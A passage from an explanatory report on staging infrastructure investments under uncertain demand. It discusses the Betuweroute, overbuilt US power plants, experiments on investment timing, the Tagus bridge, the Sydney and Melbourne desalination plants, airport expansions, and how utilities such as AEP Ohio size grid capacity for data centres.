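The record suggests that decision-makers considered the CPB's finding and rejected it, although Cantarelli and colleagues say that decision-makers did not take it into account. An official commission examined a partial line, which would cost from about 5.3 billion guilders. It also warned, in a report to the Tweede Kamer, that extra trains on the existing lines would cause much more nuisance in the towns along them than the new railway would. Reducing that nuisance to the standard set for the new line would cost about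 as much as building the whole line. Parliament also heard the case for staging in June 1995, when the GreenLeft party asked members to take the CPB's option seriously (Tweede Kamer, 1995).

A politician's wish to save face cannot fully explain the outcome either. *Reconstructie Betuweroute* (Tijdelijke Commissie Infrastructuurprojecten, 2004), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, found that successive governments of different parties steered the project past its critics. *Building the Betuweroute 'lacked real vision'* reports that Hans Boom, who managed the decision-making process at the transport ministry from 1992 to 1995, later concluded that the line had become an end in itself.

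Two cases cannot show how common lock-in is. The researchers chose well-documented projects that went ahead, then looked back for signs of commitment. A project that deserved to go ahead might show some of the same signs, since its supporters would also defend it and resist reopening the decision. Spending a lot of money does not always lock a government in either, as the cancellation of HS2's northern leg shows.

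Later traffic does not show whether staging would have been better. The CPB's *Vooruitzichten voor spoorvervoer over de Betuweroute* found that rail freight grew fairly strongly between 1996 and 2003, mainly because of ore and coal bound for Germany. That growth might have led the government to build the later section anyway, but it would have known more before paying for it.

### America's surplus power stations

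American electric utilities provide the best evidence that a surplus can stop construction, because so many of them had one at the same time. After demand growth slowed in the 1970s, they cancelled more than a hundred nuclear reactors but kept finishing other power stations they had already started. By the early 1980s, the country's generating capacity exceeded peak demand by more than 30%, compared with the 15% to 20% that utilities usually aimed for.

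Many utilities cancelled plants only after spending heavily on them. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the north-west, began building five reactors because it expected a regional shortage, but only one produced electricity. It abandoned two of the others in 1982 and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds the next year.

State regulators then had to decide who would pay for the unneeded plants. Under the "used and useful" test, customers pay only for plants that are in service and needed. The alternative test is whether the investment was prudent, meaning reasonable given what the utility knew when it made it. A plant that was sensible when ordered but unnecessary ten years later would pass the prudence test and fail the "used and useful" test.

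The US Supreme Court considered such a case in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989). Two Pennsylvania utilities had spent about $35 million and $10 million on planned nuclear plants, then cancelled them when demand fell short. The spending had been prudent, but state law barred them from recovering it from customers because the plants were never "used and useful". The court ruled that the law was constitutional.

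Thomas Lyon and John Mayo, in *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior* (2005), estimate that regulators refused to let utilities recover about $19 billion in costs between 1980 and 1991. Much of this penalized bad management rather than surplus capacity. New York's regulator, for example, disallowed about $1.4 billion spent on the Shoreham nuclear plant because it judged the spending imprudent.

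A strict used-and-useful test makes utilities more careful about building too much, but it can also make them build too little. Suppose a utility sees a one-in-five chance of recovering none of a plant's cost. To break even on average, it would have to recover 125% of the cost in the other four cases, and regulators seldom allow that.

Lyon and Mayo found that utilities invested less after a disallowance. Among other companies, mainly those with nuclear plants seem to have been affected, so there is little sign that disallowances deterred the whole industry from building. Their effect is hard to isolate, though, because interest rates, fuel prices and the rules on buying power from independent producers were also changing.

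### Finding customers for the surplus

In the 1980s, some utilities with surplus capacity tried to increase demand by offering discounts to factories and promoting electric heating. Once a power station is built, selling more electricity at any price above the running cost reduces the owner's loss. An owner can also keep surplus capacity as insurance, as some cities do with idle desalination plants.

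Rail companies do something similar with cheap off-peak tickets, but discounts can create a new peak, as they have on the crowded trains leaving Euston after 7pm. In 2015 the regulator gave a company permission to run six return trips a day between Blackpool and London, using some of the few paths available outside the peak. The company abandoned the plan during the pandemic, so the service never ran.

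The evidence for offering discounts to fill spare capacity is mostly anecdotal. Owners readily announce new customers, but it is hard to tell how many would have come without the discount. New customers can also use up the surplus, so the owner needs the next stage sooner.

### What laboratory experiments add

Experiments can separate errors of judgement from political pressure because the researcher knows the best answer. In *Learning to Wait* (2009), Ryan Oprea, Daniel Friedman and Steven Anderson had students watch the value of an investment change at random on a screen. A student could pay a fixed cost at any moment to receive the current value, but the opportunity might disappear without warning. The best strategy was to wait until the value exceeded the cost by a certain margin.

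When the best margin was small, students invested at close to the right value. When it was larger, they invested too early at first, but with practice they came close to the best strategy by the last 20 rounds. A minister usually makes such a choice about a railway only once, so the students' early rounds are probably a better guide to what a minister would do than their later ones.

Maurice Schweitzer and Gérard Cachon tested how people choose quantities in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (2000). Business students ordered stock before learning demand, which was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Each item sold for 12 units of play money, and unsold stock was worthless.

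| Cost per item | Best order | Average order | Expected profit lost by ordering the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 225 | about 177 | about 5% |
| 9 | 75 | about 134 | about 60% |

The students ordered amounts too close to average demand in both cases. They ordered too little when running out cost more than having unsold stock, and too much when unsold stock cost more. Planners who build for the central forecast make the same error.

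Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) comes closest to testing lock-in. Business students divided $20 million of research money between a company's two divisions, one of which had earlier been chosen to receive $10 million. If they learned that this division had since done badly, they gave it about $13 million when they had made the earlier choice themselves and about $9 million when someone else had.

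No one told participants in these experiments that a facility had spare capacity. Participants risked small sums or none, and in the first two experiments they knew the odds. A ministry spends public money without knowing the odds, and must answer to voters, lenders and opponents. It also employs analysts who can calculate what a student has to guess. But when Gary Bolton, Axel Ockenfels and Ulrich Thonemann repeated the stock-ordering test with experienced purchasing managers in *Managers and Students as Newsvendors* (2012), the managers' orders were also too close to average demand. The experiments make it plausible that officials would misjudge capacity even without political pressure, but they can't show how much of any real surplus resulted from such errors.

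### When it makes sense to carry on

An owner may be right to carry on despite a surplus if the next stage takes a long time to build. Long-distance trains from Euston were 52.5% full in 2011. If demand had kept growing at 5.3% a year, as it had since the mid-1990s, the same trains would have been full by about 2024, two years before HS2's first phase was due to open. At 2% a year, they would not have filled until the 2040s. It therefore made sense to keep planning in 2011, though the empty seats were a good reason to check demand again before signing the main construction contracts. The government approved main construction in April 2020, when hardly anyone was travelling by train and nobody could tell how much of the traffic would return.

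A high cost of shortage also justifies some surplus. In the stock-ordering experiment with the cheaper item, each item short cost three times as much as each item left over. The best order was large enough to meet demand three times out of four, so there would usually be stock left. A power company with the same cost ratio should expect idle capacity most of the time.

Aims other than capacity can also justify a project, if it would still be worthwhile with the capacity benefits left out of the appraisal. A new railway might be worth building for faster journeys alone. But the government should then compare it with other ways of making journeys faster, including cheaper ones that add little capacity.

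An owner who has already spent a lot may be right to finish even a project that should never have started. HS2 is projected to cost £102.7 billion, and the government had spent £46.8 billion by March 2026, including money spent on the cancelled northern leg. If the two figures are comparable, about £56 billion remains. Suppose the finished railway would bring benefits worth £70 billion. The project as a whole would lose about £33 billion, but finishing it would still be about £14 billion better than cancelling it, before counting any cancellation costs. However, if the owner underestimates the remaining cost at every review, continuing could look justified each time, and the owner could end up spending far more than the benefits are worth.

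## What has happened to projects built in stages?

HS2's first phase was not worth its cost without the later phases that governments cancelled. Owners of other projects have paid to keep the option of building a later stage, or promised to build only when a measurement reached a set level. The table compares five projects.

| Project | Paid to keep a later stage open | Trigger | Followed? | Result |
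|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagus bridge, Lisbon | Stronger steelwork and a different design | None published | Not applicable | Railway deck added in 1999 |
| Sydney desalination plant | A$120m for the site and tests | Reservoirs about 30% full | No, the government committed at 34% | Opened in 2010, idle from 2012 to 2019, in use since |
| Melbourne desalination plant | Little, because the state built a large plant at once | None | Not applicable | Finished in 2012, no water ordered until 2016 |
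| Western Sydney Airport, second runway | Land and a layout with room for it | About 37 million passengers a year | Decades away | First runway built |
| Changi Terminal 5, Singapore | A reserved site and a levy on passengers | None published | Not applicable | Paused in 2020, resumed in 2022, due in the mid-2030s |

These cases are well known, which makes them a poor guide to how often staging works. Engineers often cite the Lisbon bridge because Portugal eventually used its provision for a railway. Japan's Onaruto Bridge, which opened in 1985 between Shikoku and Awaji Island, also has space for high-speed trains below the road, but no train has crossed it. The government built the next bridge on the route for road traffic only, so trains could not continue across it.

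Nobody can observe what the alternative would have cost, either. Any saving from staging is therefore an estimate, even decades later.

### A railway deck after 33 years

The bridge over the Tagus opened in 1966 with four road lanes and no railway. New Steel Construction's *Bridge over the River Tagus* (1965) describes how the bridge's designers prepared for a railway to be added. They used high-strength steel in the trusses that stiffen the deck, so a later owner could add two tracks underneath without altering the trusses. A second set of cables would carry part of the extra load.

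Keeping the option to add a railway also influenced which design won. According to *Lizboński most wiszący ponte 25 de Abril* (Dąbrowiecki, 2019), the selection committee considered a slimmer, more aerodynamic bridge by the German engineer Fritz Leonhardt. It seemed too risky because nobody had built one at full size, and it did not guarantee that a railway could be added later. The winning American design had deeper trusses and more space between the legs of its towers. De Neufville and colleagues say that the government spent "considerably more" at first to allow for trains, but give no figure.

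In 1992 the Portuguese road authority hired the original design firm to add the railway, according to Archinect's *Seismic analysis of a dual-track railway addition to a 30-year-old suspension bridge*. The original option was for light rail, but by then the authority wanted the bridge to carry heavy freight trains as well as commuters. Road traffic had also grown more than expected. Muzeau and Baptista explain in *Récentes évolutions du pont du 25 avril à Lisbonne* that engineers had to strengthen the whole structure. They added a second pair of main cables with separate anchorages.

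One advantage of waiting was that the later designers could connect the tracks to an urban rail system that did not exist in 1966. Trains began running in July 1999 and carried 3.5 million passengers in their first year. By 2025 they carried 31.8 million a year, according to Lusa's *Trains on Lisbon 25 Abril Bridge revolutionised commuting* (2026), and the operator was short of capacity at peak times. The bridge now carries about 174 trains and 150,000 vehicles a day (Lusa's *25 Abril bridge is busiest of two Lisbon bridges across River Tagus* (2026)).

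The railway is clearly useful, but preparing for it in the 1960s was worth the money only if it saved enough later. At a discount rate of 3%, each pound spent in 1966 had to save about £2.65 in 1999, after adjusting for inflation, and at 5% it had to save £5. The preparation may well have saved that much, since the alternative was a separate railway crossing of a deep estuary, but nobody knows what that crossing would have cost.

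### Sydney acts early

In 2006 the New South Wales government shelved a plan for a desalination plant in Sydney after strong public opposition. The Institute for Sustainable Futures' *Review of the Metropolitan Water Plan*, prepared for the government, had shown that the city could protect itself from a severe drought by being ready to use groundwater and desalination. The government therefore decided to build the plant only if reservoirs fell to around 30% of capacity. Keeping the site and finishing pilot tests would cost A$120 million, according to The Leader's *Flashback Friday white elephant desal plant*.

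A$120 million was a reasonable price for the option. Postponing a A$2 billion plant for about 15 months saves that much at a discount rate of 5%, and some of the money was spent on things the plant would need anyway.

Less than a year later, with reservoirs at 34%, the state premier, Morris Iemma, promised to sign the contract if voters re-elected the government in March 2007. He said that there was no sign of the drought ending, and that other cities were building plants too, so competition for materials and expertise could cause delays and raise the price. Such competition is a weakness of any option that many owners will want to use at once, and a drought that leads one city to build a plant is likely to lead its neighbours to do the same.

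The Productivity Commission's *Australia's Urban Water Sector* (2011), a federal inquiry report, links such investments to "highly politicised decisions". Its draft was blunter about Sydney and suggested that the government had adopted a trigger plan, then "abandoned" it because of the coming election.

Sydney Water rejected this in *Australia's urban water sector* (2011). It pointed out that the plan allowed the government to change the trigger, and that reservoir levels were falling by about two percentage points a month. The plan assumed that a plant started when reservoirs were 30% full would be ready before they fell to 15%, but construction would take three years.

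These figures are stronger evidence against the 30% trigger than for acting at 34%. At two points a month, reservoirs would fall from 30% to 15% in seven and a half months, and starting at 34% gained only two more. To finish a three-year project before reservoirs reached 15% at that rate, the government would have had to start when they were 87% full. Even at one point a month, the trigger should have been 51%. Rain and water restrictions would normally slow the decline, but the 30% trigger was safe only if reservoirs fell by less than about 0.4 points a month.

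Sydney Water also cited a letter from an independent panel of experts. The panel recommended that planning continue "so that a plant could be built in a timely way", which supports staying ready to build. But it also called proceeding with the plant an essential part of the government's plan, so either side could quote the letter.

Heavy rain in June 2007 lifted Sydney's reservoirs well above 30%. The desalination plant opened in early 2010 and ran for two years, some of that time with the reservoirs full. One politician put the running cost at almost $340,000 a week, according to Eco-Business' *Sydney dams full but desal plant still pumping*. At that rate, two years of running the plant cost about A$35 million, much less than building it. The new premier, Barry O'Farrell, said changing the contract would have meant paying compensation.

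The state followed its next trigger more closely. NSW Treasury's *Protecting our water security* (2019) announced that the plant would restart in January 2019 because reservoirs had dropped to the 60% level set in the water plan. The broadcaster SBS reported that the contract required the plant to run for at least 14 months, and possibly until reservoirs recovered to 70%. Reservoirs passed 70% in early 2020, but the plant has operated ever since, at first to deal with poor water quality after bushfires and floods. It was designed for droughts but is now part of the ordinary supply. It runs on a "flexible full-time basis", according to Sydney Desalination Plant's *Our next regulatory proposal*, producing between about 20 and 91 billion litres a year.

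Wendy Craik, who led the federal inquiry, said that delaying construction could have saved about A$1 billion (Eco-Business' *Desalination timetable lashed by productivity chief*). Her estimate is plausible. Reservoirs fell to about 42% in early 2020, so a trigger that allowed for a three-year lead time would probably have started construction in 2019. Postponing A$2 billion of spending from 2007 to 2019 would have saved about A$890 million at a 5% discount rate, plus some running costs.

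However, the decision to build was easier to defend than the trigger it replaced. In 2007, nobody knew that rain was coming. If waiting had carried a one-in-twenty chance of a disastrous shortage, building early would have been worth A$890 million as long as the shortage would have cost more than about A$18 billion, or roughly A$4,000 for each of the city's more than four million people.

The government also kept the option of adding a later stage. The 2006 plan called for a plant producing 500 million litres a day, but the government built one that produces 250 million and can be expanded to double that. Officials began preliminary planning for the expansion in 2019, when reservoirs were falling at a record pace, but the plant has not been expanded.

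### Melbourne builds the large plant

Melbourne went through the same long drought, from 1997 to 2009. The state of Victoria announced a desalination plant in 2007, when the city's reservoirs were less than 30% full, and signed the contract two years later, when they were even lower. The plant can produce 150 billion litres a year. It was ready in December 2012, after the drought had ended, and the state ordered no water from it until 2016. Under the contract, the state pays the plant's private owner roughly A$600 million a year even if it orders no water.

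Researchers later tested whether a smaller or more flexible plant would have been better. They simulated year-to-year changes in rainfall and demand, and used separate scenarios for climate and population because nobody could agree on their probabilities. Building nothing was best in most simulations, but in 10% of them it cost over $10 billion more than building a small plant that the state could expand.

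Those 10% of futures add more than $1 billion to the average cost of building nothing, compared with the small plant. Building nothing could be cheaper on average only if the small plant cost at least $1.1 billion more in the other 90% of futures. A state worried about running out of water could reasonably pay for the small plant as insurance. The result depends heavily on the assumed harm from a water shortage.

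The state's water orders also suggest the plant was too large at first. The state ordered 50 billion litres for the first year of use and 15 billion for each of the next two, so a plant half the size would have been enough until 2019. It then ordered 125 billion litres for 2019–20, which that smaller plant could not have supplied without an expansion. The state might have ordered less if it had not already been paying for the capacity.

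The federal inquiry considered another alternative, using cheaper sources of water instead of desalination. According to Eco-Business' *Are we over-investing in desalination?*, the inquiry estimated that the choices made in Melbourne and Perth would cost consumers and communities A$3.1 billion to A$4.2 billion over 20 years. But cheaper water from rivers or farms may be less dependable in a long drought.

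Santa Barbara, California, had a similar experience to Melbourne's. It built a desalination plant during a drought in 1991, but the drought ended before the plant was in service. The city brought it back into use in 2017, after rebuilding much of it.

### Two airports, one trigger

In its 2016 plan for Western Sydney Airport, the Australian government set a trigger for a second runway decades in advance. It expected the airport to need the runway at about 37 million passengers a year, around 2050. The first stage has one runway and a terminal for 10 million passengers a year, with passenger flights due to start in late 2026. The owner can enlarge the terminal in steps before the second runway is needed.

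The main cost of this option is land. The government bought the 1,780-hectare site between 1986 and 1991, and successive governments then put off the airport for more than 20 years. Because they kept the land, a later government could revive the project in 2014 without first clearing a suburb.

The airport will need the second runway when traffic reaches 37 million passengers a year, so the government must decide to build it much earlier. The plan forecast 10 million passengers a year by about 2030, so traffic would have to grow by almost 7% a year to reach 37 million in 2050. The first stage took ten years from approval to its planned opening. If the second runway takes as long, the government will have to decide when traffic reaches about 19 million. The runway will also need new approvals, because the 2016 plan authorises only the first stage.

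Singapore's government announced Changi Terminal 5 in 2013. It will handle about 50 million passengers a year, more than most entire airports handle. When the pandemic almost emptied Changi in 2020, the government paused the project for two years. Work on the terminal building had not begun, so pausing was much cheaper than it would have been a few years later.

The government resumed planning in 2022, when traffic was recovering but still far below its pre-pandemic level. It had used the two-year pause to make the design more flexible. The new design lets the terminal operate as several smaller ones and lets staff separate high-risk passengers in another pandemic. Construction started in May 2025. The opening has been delayed by about five years, from around 2030 to the mid-2030s.

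Singapore has not published a traffic level that would have stopped or restarted the project, but its decision still looks sensible. Changi handled 67.7 million passengers in 2024, and its existing terminals can handle about 90 million a year. At 3% annual growth they would be full in 2034, about when the new terminal opens. At 5% they would be full around 2030, and at 2% not until 2039. With 3% growth, the new terminal would add enough capacity for about another 15 years, close to the interval between expansions that Manne's formula gives for a project with moderate economies of scale.

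### Why later stages fail for other reasons

A later stage may not be built even when demand is strong. A new government may cancel it to save money or because a rival planned it, and a government gains few votes at the next election from an expansion that opens afterward. Politics can also bring a stage forward, as the federal inquiry suspected had happened in Sydney.

The owner may be unable to use the land needed for a later stage. Tokyo's Narita airport opened in 1978 with one of its three planned runways. Farmers refused to sell land for the second, which did not open until 2002 and was about 300 metres shorter than planned. An owner can also give up the right to expand. In 1979 the operator of London's Gatwick airport signed an agreement with the county council not to build a second runway for 40 years.

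The contractor that builds the first stage gains bargaining power over later stages. It knows the structure and may own the drawings, so a rival has to charge more to cover the cost of learning about it. In Lisbon, the original design firm and builder both returned to add the railway. They would have been hard to replace, though their return does not show that they overcharged.

This problem is worse if the first stage is useless on its own. Suppose two stages are worth £800 million together, and the second costs £250 million to build. If the first stage alone is worth £400 million, the owner would pay at most £400 million for the second. If the first stage alone is worth nothing, the contractor knows that the owner would be better off paying anything up to £800 million than leaving the project unfinished.

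### Protecting a later stage

The most reliable protection is a first stage that is worth building even if no later stage follows. The Tagus bridge carried cars for 33 years before the first train, and would have been useful even if no train had ever crossed it. An owner can test a plan by calculating the first stage's NPV without the benefits of later stages. If it is negative, the owner is in effect committing to the whole project and should appraise it as a whole.

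The owner can also ask first-stage bidders to quote a price for the second stage, with an agreed adjustment for inflation. They will charge something for the risk, but they are still competing with each other. Owning the drawings and using standard connections makes it easier to hire a different contractor later.

Reserving land is often a cheaper way to keep a later stage possible than building stronger foundations, because the owner can sell the land if that stage never happens. The land also needs legal protection from development nearby, since houses under a future flight path can block a runway just as houses on the site would. But reserving land leaves its neighbours uncertain for decades, so the owner should review each reservation and release land it no longer needs. The Thames Estuary plan has this problem with land for several barrier options.

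Monitoring needs its own budget because it is easy to cut when nothing seems to be happening. It usually costs little compared with the value it protects. In the terminal example at the start, building the second stage only when a trigger was met was worth £74 million more than building it on a fixed date. Ten years of counts and forecasts at £500,000 a year would cost about £4.3 million at a 3% discount rate.

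A published trigger cannot bind a government, as Sydney's case shows, but the government then has to explain any change. Outsiders could challenge the decision to build at 34% because they knew the plan had set the trigger at 30%. Publishing the reasoning behind the trigger would have helped more, because anyone could then have seen that the lead time was too long.

Preparing in advance can also make it safe to wait longer before building. If Sydney's reservoirs fell by one percentage point a month and the plant had to be ready by the time they were 15% full, cutting the lead time from 36 months to 18 would have lowered the trigger for construction from 51% to 33%. WaterNSW's *Greater Sydney Drought Response Plan* (2026) now sets out actions for each stage of a drought and calls it essential to leave enough time to prepare.

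## How much power capacity should be committed for data centres that may not be built?

In the 1970s, American utilities built power stations for growth in demand that never came, then argued for years over who should pay for the surplus. They now have to decide how much capacity to build for data centres. Developers have asked some utilities for several times as much power as all of those utilities' existing customers use, and nobody knows how many of the projects will open.

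### Why requests are a poor forecast

Household demand is fairly easy to predict because thousands of small errors cancel out. Data centres are too large for their forecast errors to cancel out in the same way. A single campus can need as much electricity as a small city, as Cohen, Beyer and Shwisberg point out in *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand*, a brief for the American energy institute RMI.

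Suppose a utility has requests for 10,000 megawatts, and each request has an even chance of going ahead. If they come from 10,000 independent customers of one megawatt each, demand will very probably be within 100 megawatts of 5,000. If they come from ten independent campuses of 1,000 megawatts each, there is about a one-in-three chance that demand will be either 3,000 megawatts or less, or 7,000 or more. The real range is wider, because all the campuses depend on the market for computing and may succeed or fail together.

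A developer can also ask several utilities for power and build wherever it can connect first. If every developer applies in three places, the requests add up to three times the real demand, and a utility can't tell from its own list which are duplicates. A 2025 Texas law requires large new customers to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, but not in other states.

James Burke, chief executive of the power producer Vistra, said in November 2026 that speculation by developers had inflated lists of requests across the country, especially in Texas (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Burke had little reason to exaggerate the problem because Vistra gains when investors expect strong demand, though the company also gains if doubts about demand stop its rivals from building.

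Power stations and transmission lines can last for 30 or 40 years, but the initial contract for a new data centre in Ohio lasts 12 at most. The data centre's operator could pay everything it promised and still leave other customers to cover most of the cost of the infrastructure.

### AEP Ohio's shrinking list

AEP Ohio, a subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP), runs power lines in Ohio, which has attracted many data centres. In March 2023 it stopped signing up new ones in central Ohio to study how to serve them, according to the law firm Vorys. In 2024 it reported requests for 30,000 megawatts. The Marietta Times reports in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) that peak demand from all AEP Ohio customers has recently been between 8,000 and 10,500 megawatts.

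In July 2025 the state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), approved a new tariff (a set of prices and conditions) for data centres of 25 megawatts or more. Developers had to control a site, pay up to $100,000 for a study and then sign a contract guaranteeing large payments. The table combines figures from a letter that AEP Ohio (2025) sent to these developers with the results it reported to the regulator the following February.

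| Stage | Megawatts | Share of original requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests reported in 2024 | 30,000 | 100% |
| Developer paid for a study | 13,023 | 43% |
| Developer signed a contract | 5,642 | 19% |

AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts before the tariff took effect. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks* gives a total of 17,861 megawatts, which is still roughly twice the company's recent peak demand.

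The company says that the tariff filtered out speculative projects, as intended. That is probably true of many projects whose developers would not pay for a study. But the studies also showed that AEP Ohio could not serve any of the 36 sites before about the end of 2031, and some would have to wait until about 2033. A serious developer that wanted power in 2028 had good reason to go elsewhere. The 5,642 megawatts therefore measure only the demand from developers willing to accept both the contract and the wait, which may be less than the real demand.

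The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members pay for electricity and fear that a similar tariff will apply to them next, objects instead that the 30,000 figure was a claim for the media that AEP never used as a planning forecast. AEP's own documents partly support this. AEP told the grid operator PJM that it had started from about 35,000 megawatts of Ohio requests, kept only customers that controlled land and were ready to sign, and then cut the remainder to 60%, the minimum that Ohio customers had to pay for at the time. By September 2025 it was counting only customers with signed agreements, according to AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025). The drop from 30,000 to 5,642 therefore overstates how much the official forecast improved.

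An inflated forecast can cost customers money even if nobody builds anything. PJM pays power stations in advance to be available, and it buys more of this capacity when it expects higher demand. The manufacturers argue that Ohio households are already paying for data centres that have not been built, and have challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court.

Waiting for customers to sign may already have postponed one large grid upgrade. AEP Ohio calculated that a new high-voltage line from Indiana would let it serve the first 5,455 megawatts of new projects in central Ohio. The other 4,353 megawatts would need a second regional upgrade, which PJM would not start to select until those customers had signed. Developers in central Ohio signed for only 4,842 megawatts, so the new line is enough if the sites are in the right places, and the second upgrade can wait.

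The total can rise as quickly as it fell. On the day AEP Ohio reported its smaller list to the regulator, its parent company told investors that contracted new load across all its states had doubled since the autumn to 56 gigawatts (56,000 megawatts), according to T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026). By October 2026 it had reached 84 gigawatts. Most of the latest increase came from a single 10.4-gigawatt site in Ohio, according to Utility Dive's *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (2026). The customer there plans to use about as much power as all of AEP Ohio's customers use at peak.

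### A shortage and a surplus at the same time

Recent estimates suggest that utilities could commit either too little capacity or too much. In July 2026, Bank of America analysts projected that data centre demand would outpace utilities' planned capacity additions by more than 100 gigawatts through 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *AI data center growth could force US utilities to rethink generation plans*). In the November midterm elections, candidates who opposed data centres won in several parts of the US (Data Center Dynamics, 2026, *Anti-data center candidates claim victory across the US in 2026 Midterm Elections*). The analytics firm Orennia estimated that month that 191 gigawatts of planned data centres, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faced new risk after the elections (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*).

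These amounts are roughly 13% and 25% of US peak demand. Bank of America earns fees from companies that raise money to build power stations and data centres, so it benefits when clients see a need to build. Orennia sells data to energy investors, who need it most when the outlook is uncertain. Neither interest shows that an estimate is wrong.

The two estimates are compatible. A project at risk may still open, and a sensible demand forecast already leaves out many announced projects. Bank of America's analysts expect data centres to rely more on their own gas plants and batteries, so the gap they estimate is not a forecast of blackouts. A shortage in one state could coincide with a surplus in another, because a power station built for a cancelled campus in Georgia can supply little power to a new one in Ohio.

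Besides political opposition, shortages of skilled workers and equipment threaten even projects that large technology companies support, according to Martucci (2026) in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*. After the elections, utility executives talked less about their lists of data centres and more about affordable bills and other sources of growth, as Lutz (2026) found in *2026 Q3 earnings roundup*. They were speaking to nervous investors, so what they planned to build may not have changed.

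### How a minimum payment divides the loss

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* lets a data centre increase its load over up to four years. The contract must cover at least 50% of the final capacity in the first year, 65% in the second, 80% in the third and 90% in the fourth, then the full amount for another eight years. A large site pays for at least 85% of its contracted capacity even if it uses none. AEP Ohio originally asked for 90% to 95% over ten years, according to RTO Insider's *AEP Ohio Asks PUCO for Data Center-specific Tariffs*.

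Suppose the lines and substations for a 1,000-megawatt data centre cost $100 million a year, and a data centre that used its full capacity would pay all of it. The table shows how much of this cost other customers would pay each year once the load has reached its full contracted size.

| Share of capacity used | No minimum payment | 60% minimum | 85% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
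| 70% | $30m | $30m | $15m |
| 30% | $70m | $40m | $15m |
| 0% | $100m | $40m | $15m |

If the data centre stays empty, raising the minimum from zero to 85% moves $85 million a year of the loss from other customers to its owner. Those customers can then support the project with less certainty that the data centre will open. Suppose a data centre that opens at full size brings them $25 million a year in local taxes. With no minimum, building for it benefits them on average only if its chance of opening is above 80%, but with an 85% minimum, a 38% chance is enough.

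Minimum payments provide protection only until the contract ends. If the data centre never uses any power, its minimum payments over 12 years have a present value of about $664 million at a 5% discount rate. This covers only 39% of the $1.7 billion cost of the same equipment over 40 years. Another customer might take over the connection, but if many data centres fail together, there will be many unused connections and few customers for them.

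A minimum payment is also worth nothing if the developer goes bankrupt. AEP Ohio therefore requires a guarantee or collateral equal to half of the total minimum charges, which is about $461 million in this example. A developer is exempt if it has a strong credit rating and more than ten times that amount in cash, which favours the largest technology companies over small speculative firms.

A data centre can leave after a four-year ramp and five more years, but it must also pay an exit fee equal to three years of minimum charges. This brings its payments to 12 years in total, so leaving early saves it almost nothing. A developer that cancels before service begins must repay the full cost of its local connection, but not of the regional lines.

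These terms do not yet apply to the 12,219 megawatts contracted before the tariff took effect, so they protect other customers against the risk from less than a third of AEP Ohio's contracted load.

### Who accepted the terms?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the tariff and backed a rival settlement that would have moved more costs onto households, according to the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). The office represents those households and had signed the stricter settlement, which PUCO (2025) adopted because it protects other customers from the cost of underused lines.

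The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, called the tariff "knee-jerk" and said that it unlawfully singled out one line of business. The regulator cited "actual, material differences" in the service that data centres need, as News From The States reports. The coalition's objection is reasonable in principle, since an aluminium smelter that closed would leave the same lines idle. A rule based on size and uncertainty instead of industry would be easier to defend.

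Other states have moved in the same direction. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found a sharp rise since early 2025 in tariffs for large customers. Martucci (2026) reports in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* that these tariffs increasingly use all three measures. In September 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to stop data centres shifting costs onto other customers. Howland (2026) reports in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that the research firm ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill mainly to reinforce what states were already doing.

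### Paying for the power stations

AEP Ohio owns no power stations, so its contracts cover the wires but not the power stations that will supply the electricity. PUCO later ordered that the cost of supplying a data centre on AEP Ohio's default rate should not affect other customers on that rate. But a large new customer can still push up the wholesale price that everyone in the region pays. The economist Severin Borenstein argues in *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (Energy Institute Blog, 2026) that making data centres cover their own costs is not as simple as it sounds.

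Where a utility owns power stations, the regulator can approve new ones in blocks. Suppose data centres have requested 3,000 megawatts from a utility and signed contracts for 1,000. The regulator could approve 1,000 megawatts now, allow spending on land and permits for another 1,000, and let construction of that second block start only when contracts cover most of it. The utility would lose some economies of scale and might have to wait longer for turbines.

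A data centre can use its own generators or batteries until the next block is ready. If the project fails, the owner may be able to move or sell this equipment. Some companies even plan to do without the grid. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered site that Amazon is developing in West Texas and one of about 2 gigawatts that Microsoft is developing nearby with Chevron. Other electricity customers face little risk from an off-grid site, but they also lose its contribution to the cost of the grid. Pomerantz warns that Amazon's site could become the country's largest single source of carbon emissions.

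### Data centres that can briefly use less

A utility may need to build less if data centres cut their demand at the busiest times. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a February 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, estimated how much new load the 22 largest American grid areas could take with such cuts. These areas account for 95% of US demand.

The researchers set a limit for each area, equal to the peak demand that planners are already prepared to serve. They then added a constant new load and reduced it in any hour when the total would exceed the limit. If the limit is 100 gigawatts and the new load is 10, for example, the new customers must cut their use to 6 whenever everyone else needs 94. With D for existing demand in an hour, N for the new load and L for the limit, the share of energy the new customers give up in a year is

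sum over all hours of max(0, D + N − L) / (8,760 × N)

The researchers increased N until this share reached a chosen level.

| Energy given up in a year | Equivalent hours of complete shutdown | New load the grids could take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 44 | 98 GW |
| 1% | 88 | 126 GW |

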